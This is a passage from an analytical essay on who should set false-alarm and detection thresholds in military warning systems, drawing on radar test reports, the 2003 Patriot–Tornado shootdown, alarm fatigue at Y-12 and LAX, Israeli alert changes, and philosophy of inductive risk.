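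Air-defence radars elsewhere had about one false alarm every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day. Their operators watched the screen full-time and could check on the next scan whether a blip was real. One false alarm a day suited a crew of ten with other work to do, so choosing that rate was a judgment about staffing as much as electronics. Naka and Ward write only that this rate "was desired" and do not say who chose it.

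Tests of the equipment support the engineers' claim that outsiders would find the settings hard to judge. With the threshold at 35 on the meter, the alarm gave two false alarms an hour. At 40 it gave about one a week, and at 50 the testers observed none. Raising the threshold from 35 to 40 cut false alarms by a factor of more than 300, but it also made the alarm miss weaker signals. The effect of a setting also depends on the design. A later version of the alarm checked 18 bands of distance instead of six, so with the same chance of error in each decision it would have given about three false alarms a day.

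Engineers are also better placed to recognise when the threshold is not the problem. At two training sites in Illinois, the staff connected the radars to the power supply that ran the heating and ventilation compressors. A compressor starting up could set off false alarms, and the crews reported that the radars did not work. A higher threshold might have stopped the false alarms, but it would also have shortened the radars' range. The right fix was a different power connection, which the Arctic sites had from the start.

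The later history of the line is less favourable to the engineers. Birds and bush pilots set off many false alarms on the radars that covered the gaps between stations, and the Air Force retired those radars after a few years. The stations switched off the alarms on the main search radars. Naka and Ward say this was most likely because operators had trouble tuning them. With the alarms off, there were no warnings, false or real, so the engineers' careful choice of one false alarm a day no longer had any effect.

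### Birds and small targets at Barter Island

Engineers faced the bird problem again at Barter Island, Alaska, the site of the first station on the old line. By 1990 the island had an unattended radar, Bar-Main, that was part of the newer North Warning System. The specification allowed at most 15 false reports per scan. *Test Report for AN/FPS-124 Field Testing of False Reports Study* (Mattisinko, 1992) records an average of 41 reports per scan in spring and summer, with peaks of 78. Most came from birds. Echoes from separate flocks could combine to look like one object moving at up to 600 knots.

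Reducing these false reports could also improve detection. The radar could follow about 200 objects at once, and birds often brought it close to that limit, leaving little capacity for new targets.

The contractor, Unisys, changed the software so that very slow echoes could no longer start a new track and a track needed better evidence to count as credible. The radar also had a speed threshold and did not report anything slower. In August 1990 engineers tested several combinations. The counts below include real aircraft.

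| Software | Speed threshold | Reports per scan |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 knots | average of about 30 |
| Modified | 90 knots | fewer than 1 |
| Modified | 60 knots | about 3 |
| Modified | 40 knots | 1.8 |

With the threshold at 90 knots, only eight tracks in six hours came from migrating birds. When the engineers lowered it to 60 knots at midnight, the birds reappeared. A threshold of 40 knots produced fewer reports than 60, because the wind had dropped. Earlier in the week, winds of up to 30 knots had pushed flocks past the 60-knot threshold. Someone who saw only the table might conclude that 40 knots was stricter than 60. With the original software at 40 knots, the radar followed about five times as many objects as with the modified software.

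The engineers also checked whether the changes made the radar worse at detecting small targets. A helicopter towed metal spheres with radar cross-sections of 0.1 and 0.5 square metres. Radar cross-section measures how large an object appears to a radar. The modified software reported the smaller sphere steadily out to 45 miles, compared with 42 for the original. It reported the larger sphere steadily out to 45 miles, compared with 58 for the original, though intermittent reports continued to 63.

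The modified software also lost the small sphere more often. It dropped a track after three missed detections in a row, compared with eight for the original. On one outbound run, the modified version lost the sphere at 11 miles and did not report it again until 16.5 miles, while the original kept a patchy track through most of that stretch. The engineers then changed the limit to five misses. Mattisinko cautions that reflections from the sea and the weather could affect such results, and recommends checking the data for new problems before adopting the software permanently.

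Mattisinko nevertheless concluded that the radar met its specification, which required it to report a target of 1 square metre between 5 and 65 miles. The specification did not cover tracking a target a tenth of that size. It allowed 15 false reports per scan, and the modified software produced far fewer, so the software could perhaps have kept the eight-miss rule and stayed within the limit. The choice between fewer bird reports and steadier tracks of small objects was made in a software patch, and it affects what kind of attack the radar is likely to miss. The tests also did not measure how many slow aircraft each speed threshold would hide.

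### Misses that engineers cannot count

The radar at Bar-Main recorded bird reports around the clock, but the engineers had to create small targets with a helicopter. Data from nuclear warning systems is similarly imbalanced because the systems have never had a real attack to detect. Engineers who raise a threshold can therefore see the reduction in false alarms much more clearly than the increased risk of missing an attack.

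A perfect test record does not show that a warning system's miss rate is zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a rule to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication. After *n* operations without one, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For a warning system with miss rate *m*, the chance of *n* independent tests without a miss is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 gives the miss rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely. That rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The approximation works well when *n* is above 30.

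By this rule, 60 successful tests show only that the miss rate is probably below 5%. In the previous section's example, that result would rule out a threshold of 5, which misses 15.9% of attacks, but could not distinguish a threshold of 4 from one of 3. The Distant Early Warning Line was supposed to detect bombers with at least 99.9% certainty. To demonstrate that by testing alone, the Air Force would have needed about 3,000 independent flights across the line without a miss. In practice, Naka calculated the system's detection probability and confirmed it with a limited number of flights.

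Public reports on today's warning satellites do not give enough data for even this calculation. The 2012 *SBIRS* report from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, found that the infrared satellites and their ground system detected every missile event in that year's test periods. The events included real launches and simulations, but the public summary does not say how many. With 30 events, the true miss rate could have been as high as 10%, while with 3,000 it would probably have been below 0.1%.

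The rule also depends on the tests resembling the real event. Real launches are good evidence that a satellite can detect an ordinary rocket, but much weaker evidence that it can detect an attack by an enemy who has studied the sensor and tries to defeat it. DOT&E's *SBIRS* report for 2019 said that the Air Force could not imitate some of the emerging threats to the satellites. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* report for 2025 listed realistic threats and reliable simulation among the five main challenges in testing US missile defences, and said that adversaries were developing threats faster than testers could build targets and models of them. The Space Force used modelling and simulation for the operational test of an upgrade to the way the warning radar at Clear, Alaska, classifies objects.

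Engineers have to decide which attacks to simulate and how clever to assume the enemy will be. This weakens the claim that choosing a threshold is purely a matter of measurement, but it doesn't show that commanders or politicians know the miss rate any better than engineers do.

### Criteria for every missile in the world

Such assumptions can remain in a default setting long after anyone last thought about them. On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, and the battery's crew fired in self-defence.

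The British inquiry's report, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), says that the computer's criteria were "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado's flight path met these criteria as the aircraft began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and fitted to the weapons Iraq was known to have, and it listed their breadth as a contributory factor.

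The wide classification criteria were one of several factors, which also included the rules of engagement, the Patriot crew's training, the battery's poor communications and a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the Patriot's electronic query. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. US Central Command's investigators attributed the misidentification to the failed identification equipment and found that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an American military news report. But Caplin (2004), the British minister who announced the inquiry's findings to Parliament, also named the wide classification criteria.

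Broad criteria make sense if the battery might face any missile in the world and missing one would be disastrous, but less sense where the enemy has few such missiles and the sky is full of friendly aircraft. The formula for the best threshold accounts for both considerations through the base rate and the harm each kind of error would do, but the Patriot's criteria were already fixed before the war began. A US task force made a related criticism of the battery's largely automatic procedure, describing it as "a design that would be needed for heavy missile attacks", according to MIT Technology Review.

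The case shows that a technical default can contain a judgment about the enemy and about which error is worse, and that a crew trained to trust the system may act on that judgment without knowing it is there. It does not show that engineers chose the criteria badly, because the inquiry summary does not identify who chose them.

### Meeting a stated target

Engineers can reply that they never needed to make that judgment. If a competent authority tells them how many false alarms it will accept, they can find the threshold that detects the most attacks within that limit, as Neyman and Pearson described. They can then keep the system at that rate as the noise changes. The target for the Distant Early Warning Line alarm was one false alarm a day, and Naka devised a procedure for adjusting the receiver to meet it. The target at Bar-Main was 15 false reports per scan, and the engineers achieved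 a much lower rate.

This is a good answer to the charge that engineers impose their own values, but only if the target is complete. The authority at Bar-Main set a limit on false reports and a required range for an object of 1 square metre. It had not said how much tracking of smaller objects it was willing to lose, so the engineers had to decide. A complete target would also specify the conditions in which the miss rate must hold, such as jamming or several missiles arriving together.

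Some targets are also impossible to meet. With a given radar, engineers cannot reduce false alarms below a certain rate without missing more attacks, and they would have to tell the authority what a better radar would cost. Stating the right target for the Patriot in Iraq would have required knowing which missiles Iraq had and how many friendly aircraft would be flying nearby. Radar expertise could not have supplied that information, which came from intelligence officers and air commanders.

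## The case for commanders and operators

The best threshold depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm each kind of error would do, and a radar can measure neither. Commanders follow the enemy's movements and weapons from day to day, so they have some basis for judging the likelihood of an attack. They also know how many of their bombers could get away in time and how much fuel, sleep and readiness they would lose by reacting to a false alarm. If a warning fails, their own forces suffer and they have to answer for it. They can also change a rule within minutes, faster than engineers can test a patch. Operators have a related claim because they have to respond to every alarm and are the first to notice when people stop believing the alarms.

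### Speed before certainty

The best documentary evidence for this view is SI 534-16, Strategic Command's 2011 instruction. As Hayes quotes it, theatre commanders, who lead US forces in regions abroad, adopted a strategy called "assured" warning because shorter-range missiles arrive so quickly. Crews prioritise the fastest possible report over an unambiguous one, and commanders accept that more reports will be false. Strategic warning, which informs decisions about nuclear weapons, instead has "little room for error", and its reports must be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous.

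The theatre and strategic warning services use the same infrared satellites, and the same control station in Colorado releases data to both, so their different standards reflect the consequences of mistakes more than the quality of the sensors. Troops who take shelter unnecessarily lose a few minutes, while a false strategic warning could contribute to a nuclear war. Attacks with shorter-range missiles are also much more common. For both reasons, the same infrared reading can justify a theatre report without justifying a strategic one.

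Theatre crews report first and leave much of the checking until afterwards. The Missile Warning Center hears a crew's voice report at the same time as the forces at risk, and only then works out whether the event was real. If a crew has sent a false report, it must immediately send a cancellation and announce it on a conference call.

The instruction lists two kinds of error, the "false report" and the "mission failure". A crew can cancel a false report, but it cannot make up the time lost in a mission failure, when it fails to release an event that met the criteria. An operator in doubt therefore has good reason to release, which is what a commander who puts speed first would want.

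The strategic standard requires speed, accuracy and certainty together, without ranking false alarms against missed attacks. No detector can always provide all three when noise and real missiles produce overlapping readings. Hayes considers it "often misleading if not delusional" to base procedures on unambiguous information. Theatre commanders at least acknowledged the trade-off and chose which error to risk. This counts in favour of commanders, but their choice concerned warnings to take shelter, so it does not show that the same officers should decide how much evidence a president needs.

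### One press or two

In peacetime, an operator on a theatre crew must take two separate actions to send a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. One person can perform both actions, which are meant to prevent accidental releases. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may allow a single action.

How much dropping the second press raises the chance of an accidental report depends on whether the two presses are independent. Suppose an operator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of pressing the button by mistake while handling a message. If a second mistaken press were independent of the first, the chance of both would be 1 in a million, and dropping the second press would make accidental reports a thousand times more likely. But the same person makes both presses within seconds, and someone who does this every day may come to make them as one movement. If a fifth of mistaken first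 presses lead straight to a second, the chance of an accidental report is about 1 in 5,000, and dropping the second press makes one only five times more likely.

Neither figure covers an operator who mistakes sunlight for a missile, because that operator will press the button as many times as the procedure requires. The second action protects against slips of the hand but does little about errors of judgment. Removing it saves a moment without lowering the threshold for evidence. It also removes one way of missing an attack, in which the operator presses once and assumes the report has been sent.

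Accidental reports also become more frequent as the number of messages rises. Hayes contrasts the 6 to 20 missiles that a crew at the Colorado station might see on a quiet shift with the hundreds that countries at war may fire in a day. With 10 messages a day, the two-action rule and the linked slips described above, a crew would send an accidental report about once every 500 days. With 300 messages a day and a single action, it would send one about every three days. These rates are invented, but in this example the extra traffic multiplies accidental reports by 30, while dropping the second action multiplies them by only five.

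In a war, one accidental report among hundreds of real ones may do little harm because people are already taking shelter, but in a crisis before any fighting, it could look like the first attack. Even so, the instruction gives site commanders the same discretion in both situations.

### Separating assessment from response

A commander's stake in the outcome can also distort the choice of threshold. In 1980 SAC managed the warning sensors, another Air Force command ran the communications, and NORAD's commander interpreted the data. Hart and Goldwater thought this arrangement split responsibility too widely, and recommended a study of how to put the resources under one commander. SAC was one of the two obvious candidates, but it also commanded the bombers and land-based missiles, so giving it the whole warning mission would have made one commander responsible for both assessing an attack and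 responding to it.

Hart and Goldwater asked officers and civilians across the Department of Defense about combining those roles, and none disagreed with keeping them separate. The two jobs would require different judgments, both made at "a time of incredible tension and pressure." The senators recommended separation, but they acknowledged that the question had received little or no formal study and called their conclusion intuitive.

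The formula for the best threshold supports their intuition. If the system missed an attack, SAC could lose its bombers on the ground. If it gave a false alarm, the direct harm to SAC was mostly wasted fuel and tired crews. Other people would bear much of the remaining risk, such as a mistaken launch or a Soviet reaction to the alert. In the earlier worked example with a single sensor, even an honest, careful commander who counted only one four-hundredth of the total harm from a false alarm would set the threshold one unit lower than someone who counted all of it. Lowering it from 5 to 4 raises false alarms from about one every six or seven years to 17 a year.

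The bias can also go the other way, since a commander whose base stops work at every alarm may want a higher threshold than is best for the country. The problem in both cases is that the person choosing the threshold suffers more from one kind of error than from the other.

Even if someone else assesses the evidence of an attack, the commander of the bombers must still set a threshold for acting on that assessment. Hart and Goldwater wrote that SAC's commander "must have the authority" to send crews to their aircraft. Under their proposal, the same commander would not also decide how strong the evidence was.

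SI 534-16 normally separates assessing an attack from controlling the nuclear forces. NORAD's commander assesses attacks on North America. If the responsible command cannot make its assessment, Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear forces, takes over. This backup means someone can still assess an attack, but it combines the two roles when the warning system may already be damaged.

### Alarms that people stop answering

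Operators can make a threshold irrelevant by ignoring the alarm. On 28 July 2012, three protesters cut through the fences around a uranium store at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), one officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another did not notice the intruders while operating a camera that showed them. Officers heard hammering on the wall and assumed it came from maintenance workers.

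The plant had hundreds of false alarms a month (Dillon, Burns and John, 2018, *Insights for Critical Alarm-Based Warning Systems from a Risk Analysis*). A senior security official told the inspectors that false alarms and the habit of sending guards to make up for broken equipment may have made the force complacent. The security failure had other causes too, including a fixed camera covering the place where the protesters broke in, which had been out of order for about six months.

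Staff at Los Angeles International Airport disabled the automatic alerts on a radar system that warned controllers when two aircraft were about to collide on a runway. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2006) found that reflections from a construction area had caused a false alert, so the system ran in a "limited" mode while engineers worked on the problem. On 26 July 2006, an airliner strayed onto a runway where another was taking off. The tower first estimated that the second aircraft cleared it by less than 50 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Just Seconds From Disaster at LAX*. Controllers said the alarm might have given them a chance to tell the pilot to abandon the take-off.

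Switching off an alarm moves the operating point to the bottom left corner of the ROC curve, where there are no false alarms and no detections. Operators with only an on-off switch must choose between that corner and the designers' setting. This is a good argument for giving them a safer way to reduce false alarms, but not necessarily for letting them set the threshold as they like.

In *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, Cazares (2017) explains why developers and operators can disagree about the same machine. Developers look at the share of threats it detects and the share of harmless items it flags, while operators notice what share of its alarms are real. In an invented example, a cargo scanner detects 90 of 100 bombs and wrongly flags 500 of 10,000 harmless items. Its developers may be pleased with those rates, but its operators would find that about 85% of its alarms are false.

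Cazares proposes keeping the scanner's threshold and sending the 590 flagged items to a second, more expensive machine. That machine correctly flags 88 bombs and wrongly flags only 20 harmless items, so about four in five of its alarms are real. The drawbacks are that two more bombs are missed and a second machine has to be bought. Operators' complaints can therefore be a sign that a system needs another stage of checking, even when its first threshold is reasonable.

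Experiments do not give a simple rule for how many false alarms people will tolerate. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) cites a large body of research in which people ignore alarms after many false ones. In the paper's own experiment, when the explosives detector marked the wrong part of an X-ray image, professional airport screeners missed more knives elsewhere in the bag. A false alarm can therefore draw attention away from a real threat even when the operator takes the alarm seriously.

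In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings of road hazards once the experimenters added false alarms, whether the system's overall reliability was high or low. Some earlier studies had found that drivers responded more to reliable systems, while others found similar responses at different false-alarm rates. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to act as military operators or social media moderators. Each saw 14 images with at most one false alarm. Trust depended on accuracy, when the error came and how serious it was. The participants were online volunteers in a short session, so the result is weak evidence of how a trained crew would behave after years of false alarms.

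Evidence from the war in Ukraine also suggests that accuracy is only part of the problem. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied more than 3,000 alerts. An earlier version, *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, reports that people moved quickly to shelter at first but responded less over time. Changes in alert quality did not explain the decline, and people responded least when they had been living under a long state of emergency. The paper estimates that a sustained response could have prevented a further 8–15% of civilian casualties in the later periods. If exhaustion was the cause, raising the threshold would not have solved the whole problem.

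### Changing alerts during a war

Israel is the clearest recent example of a military adjusting public missile alerts while under attack. Its Home Front Command, the branch of the armed forces responsible for civil defence, changed its procedure in June 2025 after Iranian missiles killed three civilians in one night. According to Ynet's *Home Front Command revamps missile alert policy after deadly glitch*, the new procedure included a preliminary alert 15 to 30 minutes before an expected attack. The command would issue it when Iran appeared to be preparing to fire, before any launch.

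Within days, the preliminary alert had failed in two ways. The Jerusalem Post (2025) reported that one alert kept people near shelters for about four hours because Iran did not fire when expected. On another occasion Iran fired early, so people had no preliminary alert and less than ten minutes to prepare. The command concluded that Iran was changing its firing patterns and dropped the preliminary alert. It would instead wait for a confirmed launch and give about ten minutes' notice, according to JNS's *IDF to abandon pre-launch warnings urging civilians to stay near bomb shelters* (2025).

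The command needed better evidence, so it waited, in effect raising the threshold from signs of preparation to evidence of a launch. People lost up to 20 minutes of notice but gained a more dependable alert. A lower threshold would have brought more long waits, and a slightly higher one more surprises.

In March 2026, two weeks into another war with Iran, the command replaced its four broad early-warning regions with 21 smaller zones. Ynet reported that the aim was to send fewer alerts to places not threatened by a missile or falling debris. The command did not publish the full list of zones. Smaller zones also leave less margin if the predicted impact point is wrong.

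In The Media Line's *Missile Barrage, Endless Sirens*, an Israeli military official said that alerting half the country every time would damage the economy and disrupt schools, and that repeated alerts without visible attacks could reduce public trust. The official described keeping the economy going as one of the command's missions. This is evidence that commanders can consider the wider harm from false alarms. It also shows a military command weighing civilian safety against economic disruption, a judgment many people would expect elected leaders to make.

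The command has also begun issuing some alerts earlier. Fabian (2026), in *IDF triples warning time for rocket attacks on Eilat to 90 seconds*, reported that people in the city would get an extra minute to reach shelter. In June 2026 the command gave its phone app separate colours and sounds for preparing, taking shelter and the all-clear (Ganot 2026, *Yellow, red, green*). Separate stages let the command tell people to prepare on weaker evidence than it would need to order them to shelter.

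This record supports the claim that commanders can adapt quickly, but these commanders had unusually good feedback. Iran fired 550 missiles in the 40-day war of 2026, or about 14 a day, according to Israel Hayom's *Iran's next war could hit Israel faster than ever* (2026). The command could soon see whether its alerts had come too early, too late or in the wrong place. Commanders of nuclear warning systems, like their engineers, have no real attacks to learn from. If they rely on experience alone, they will find many reasons in peacetime to raise the threshold and almost none to lower it.

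### The mission and the country

Commanders may give their own operation more weight than the people it puts at risk. In May 2026 Israel Hayom reported that the Home Front Command expected the next war with Iran to begin without advance notice to the public, local authorities or hospitals, so that Israel could surprise Iran. The command acknowledged that this secrecy would reduce protection. The decision concerned notice that a war was about to start, not sirens for missiles already in flight, and political leaders might well have made the same choice. Still, it shows that a body responsible for warning can put a military plan ahead of warning.

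Defenders of military control can answer that commanders should set only those thresholds whose errors mainly affect their own forces, such as the threshold for ordering troops to take shelter. That limit is harder to maintain when the enemy has nuclear weapons, because a theatre report may affect strategic decisions. SI 534-16 describes an error called "event mistyping", which includes confusing a theatre missile with an event in a separate early-warning category. The instruction calls correct typing critical because it prompts actions "at the operational and strategic levels". Hayes argues that loose links between regional commands once helped to contain such mistakes, and fears that a more centralised system could now spread them within seconds. A theatre commander who accepts more false reports may therefore be accepting a risk for the whole country.

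Crisis pressure adds to this danger because it tends to push settings towards earlier alarms. A site commander may drop the second release action. Blair describes a similar relaxation at NORAD, where strategic intelligence counted as one of the two indications needed for high confidence. Commanders can reply that the threshold should fall in a crisis because an attack is more likely then.

That reply is incomplete, because the harm from a false alarm may also rise in a crisis, when leaders are more likely to believe the alarm and the enemy is more likely to mistake a protective step for preparation to attack. In the earlier example, a crisis made an attack in any given minute about 120 times more likely. If it also made a false alarm 120 times more harmful, the best threshold would not change. Commanders may see the increased likelihood of attack more clearly than the increased harm from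 a false alarm, since their intelligence reports are mainly about the enemy. One safeguard would be to let them loosen a setting only within limits agreed in peacetime, and to restore the normal setting automatically after a fixed period. This would let them act within minutes while preventing them from relaxing the rule further and further as the pressure grew.

Local changes may also combine in ways that nobody at a single site can see. The two-sensor system from the worked example raises an alarm only if both sensors exceed a threshold of 3, and it gives about one false alarm a year. If each site commander lowers the threshold to 2 without telling the other, each sensor's own false alarms become 17 times more frequent. Both commanders might accept that increase because the other sensor is there as a check, but false alarms from the whole system rise to about 270 a year.

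Prompt reporting would make such changes visible. SI 534-16 already requires theatre warning units to report immediately any change in capability they expect to last more than two minutes, along with its cause and likely recovery time. A similar rule could cover thresholds and release procedures. The provision for single-action release, as Hayes quotes it, does not require notifying anyone.

Reports help only if someone works out their combined effect. At Y-12, contractors and federal officials received a daily list of faulty equipment but did not assess how the faults together affected security. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that quarterly reports to headquarters, based on the contractors' self-assessments, continued to describe the security systems favourably. If site commanders are to adjust their own settings, somebody above them has to track the changes across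 the network and have the authority to reverse them.

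## The case for senior political authority

Setting a launch threshold means trading the risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake against the risk of failing to retaliate after a real attack. Engineers can estimate how often each error would occur, and commanders can estimate which forces they would lose in each case. But people who agree on every fact could still disagree about how much risk of accidental war a country should accept to be surer of retaliating, and whole populations would bear the consequences of that choice. Supporters of political control therefore conclude that leaders accountable to the public should make it.

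On this view, the president would approve a limit on false alarms, the evidence required for each kind of action, and the conditions under which commanders may relax the rules. Engineers would then find radar settings that meet those requirements, and commanders would apply them.

### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can avoid such judgments. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they cannot:

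1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, in an ethical sense.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their work.

A manufacturer should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had consciously considered that question.

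Rudner's argument seems to apply to attack warning, because a crew that reports a missile accepts a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Its fourth premise is close to the formula for the best threshold. But its conclusion is only that somebody makes a value judgment. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about the values they used, and did not propose handing the choice to politicians. The case for political authority therefore needs a further premise, that people accountable to the public should make value judgments with such large consequences. That premise comes from political philosophy, and a defender of military control could reject it while accepting everything Rudner said.

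Jeffrey (1956) rejected the first premise in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. The evidence might justify giving the vaccine to pet monkeys but not to children, so neither accepting nor rejecting the batch would be right for both the vet and the doctor. If the laboratory applied the children's standard to both, the monkeys would wrongly go without the vaccine. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report the probability that the vaccine is safe and let the vet and the doctor each decide whether to use it.

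The same satellite reading may lead one officer to start bomber engines, another to call a conference, and a president to consider a launch. A single alarm threshold applies the same standard to all three decisions, but if the system reports a probability, each person can apply a different threshold. This suits political control well, because experts estimate how likely an attack is and the president decides whether that is likely enough to act on.

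Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, which also requires a judgment about whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but admitted that this was a serious difficulty for the theory. In practice a warning officer has to report something, but the choice between reporting 10% and 12% usually matters less than the choice between alarm and silence. Jeffrey's proposal therefore reduces the role of the expert's value judgment but does not remove it.

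A further problem is that experts make consequential choices before they have any probability to report. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, used studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical, to show that the harm from possible errors bears on how scientists choose methods, describe data and interpret them. Warning systems involve similar choices, such as the tracking rules that engineers changed at Bar-Main. A filter can remove a signal, so that no probability appears on a screen. Any probability a president receives therefore depends on many earlier judgments about which errors to risk.

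Engineers could answer by reporting how much the probability would change under other methods. They have time for that when a system is being approved, but not during an attack.

Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion on more practical grounds. Advisers have to put their findings into a form policymakers can use, which involves value judgments. If the only options are "high" and "low" confidence, for example, a commander has to decide where low confidence ends.

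A crew that follows written release criteria does not have to weigh the harm of each error during the event, so political leaders who want control over that judgment need to approve the criteria in advance. Many philosophers who accept Rudner's argument also hold that values may affect how much evidence a claim needs but are not themselves evidence for it. On this view, a president could decide how sure NORAD must be, but could not tell NORAD what its satellites have detected.

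### Sending a confidence level instead of an alarm

NORAD already sends graded reports, in which its commander states high or low confidence, but two grades lose a lot of information. In the earlier worked example, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack each year, a sensor reading of 6 implies an 11% probability of attack, 6.5 implies 72%, and 7 implies 98%. If "high confidence" covered every reading from 6 upwards, a president would hear the same words in all three cases.

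A numerical probability would distinguish them, but it would depend on the assumed base rate. In the 30-day crisis from the same example, when the chance of attack rises to 1 in 100, a reading of 6 implies a probability of 94% instead of 11%. Most of that increase comes from a judgment about the enemy's intentions, which a commander makes for the president by sending only the final figure.

The commander could instead send the likelihood ratio, which is about 66 million for a reading of 6 in both cases, and a separate estimate of how likely an attack was beforehand. The president could then see how much of the alarm came from the sensors. Few people could interpret such a report under pressure, but staff could prepare a table in advance. The figures would also look more exact than they are. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats these probabilities as degrees of belief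 and warns that they may be "fuzzy" because so little evidence supports them.

Graded reports do not settle which events should reach the president. In 1983 NORAD held 255 display conferences on possible threats, or about five a week. Someone at a lower level has to screen out most such events, and the rule for doing so is another threshold.

Accounts of that rule differ. Marsh's thesis describes the president as joining the conferences only if NORAD's commander reports high confidence, but in its timelines the commander calls the president's conference with either high or low confidence. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) says the White House receives an alert at medium or high confidence. The difference matters because a president who hears only high-confidence reports cannot choose to act on a weaker warning, or even prepare for one.

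Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, show how someone could apply a leader's values at this stage. In their model, an intelligence analyst receives signals over time and repeatedly decides whether to alert a senior decision-maker or wait for more evidence. The analyst does the following in each period:

1. Update the probability of each possible stage of the crisis, allowing for unreliable sources.
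2. Project how soon the crisis could turn into an attack.
3. Compare the cost of an alert now with the expected cost of waiting, including the value of any evidence that might arrive.

Every alert, true or false, does some harm, such as lost training. A missed alert does much more harm, and an alert that comes too late for the planned response counts as missed. Each type of alert has its own planned response, so the system has several thresholds. Blum and Paté-Cornell applied the model to Pearl Harbor and found that even fairly low probabilities of attack could have been worth reporting because the possible losses were so large.

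Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that the analyst and the leader agree, and they use the leader's preferences throughout, leaving disagreement for other work. This assumption may not hold in nuclear warning, because a commander whose forces are at risk may weigh false alarms against missed attacks differently than a president would. The model therefore supports delegation only after political leaders have stated their preferences clearly enough for a commander to apply them. Leaders could later check how the commander applied them by reviewing events that the commander did not pass on to the president.

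### Always and never

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver described a similar problem in the control of nuclear weapons as the "always/never" dilemma. Leaders want the weapons always to work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and never to go off otherwise. Measures that serve one aim can undermine the other. A lock that needs a code from the president makes an unauthorised launch harder, but could prevent retaliation if the code failed to arrive.

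Feaver contrasted two ways for civilians to deal with this. Under assertive control, they control the weapons tightly with locks, custody rules and close supervision, which favours "never". Under delegative control, they give officers more freedom to act, which favours "always". Feaver expected a state to delegate more if its weapons were vulnerable to a sudden attack, and to control them more assertively if its leaders distrusted their officers.

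Marsh makes the same contrast with the terms "negative control", which prevents unauthorised use, and "positive control", which ensures that an ordered launch happens on time. The priority is preventing unauthorised use in peacetime and carrying out orders once a war begins. A Hudson Institute paper on launch-on-warning policy describes a similar tension between the risks of deliberate nuclear use and of accidents.

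This framework does not account for false alarms. If a president believes a false alarm and orders a launch, the order is legitimate, the codes are valid and the weapons work as intended, so assertive control over the weapons does not prevent the mistake. A country can therefore have strict civilian control of its missiles and still let officers decide what evidence the civilian in charge sees.

Supporters of political authority want to extend assertive control from the weapons to the warning criteria. This would create a problem like the one Feaver identified. If every change to the criteria needed the president's approval, a commander could be unable to change the peacetime settings when communications failed. Limits agreed in advance would avoid this, but they would have to give the commander some discretion.

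### How launch policy sets the cost of a false alarm

The harm from a false alarm depends on the action it triggers, so a country's launch policy largely determines that harm. Jeffrey compared betting on whether the ice on a lake is thick enough with skating on it. Bettors can adjust how much money they stake to how confident they are, but a skater cannot choose to fall only partway in.

Bombers allow a lower-risk response because their crews can start their engines, take off and fly to holding positions, then return if the alarm is false. Marsh points out that missiles cannot be recalled once launched. A low threshold may therefore suit bombers, even though most alarms will be false, but would be reckless for missiles. In the worked example, if missing an attack is a million times as bad as starting the engines unnecessarily, the best threshold is about 4. If a mistaken missile launch is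 as bad as failing to launch in time, the best threshold is about 6.3.

Even reversible steps can alarm an enemy, so a political leader setting the alarm threshold for bombers would have to consider how the enemy might react as well as the fuel the aircraft would use.

The choice of targets in a war plan also helps determine how harmful a late warning would be. According to the National Security Archive (2019), US planners classified Soviet and Chinese missile bases, air bases and command centres as "time urgent" targets and sought the ability to strike them as soon as warning arrived. Missiles that stay in their silos until an attack lands may be too late to destroy such targets, though they could still hit factories or other targets that do not move or disappear. If only officers see the connection between targets and warning, a president may approve a war plan without realising that it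 creates pressure for a lower threshold.

### Two models from 1985

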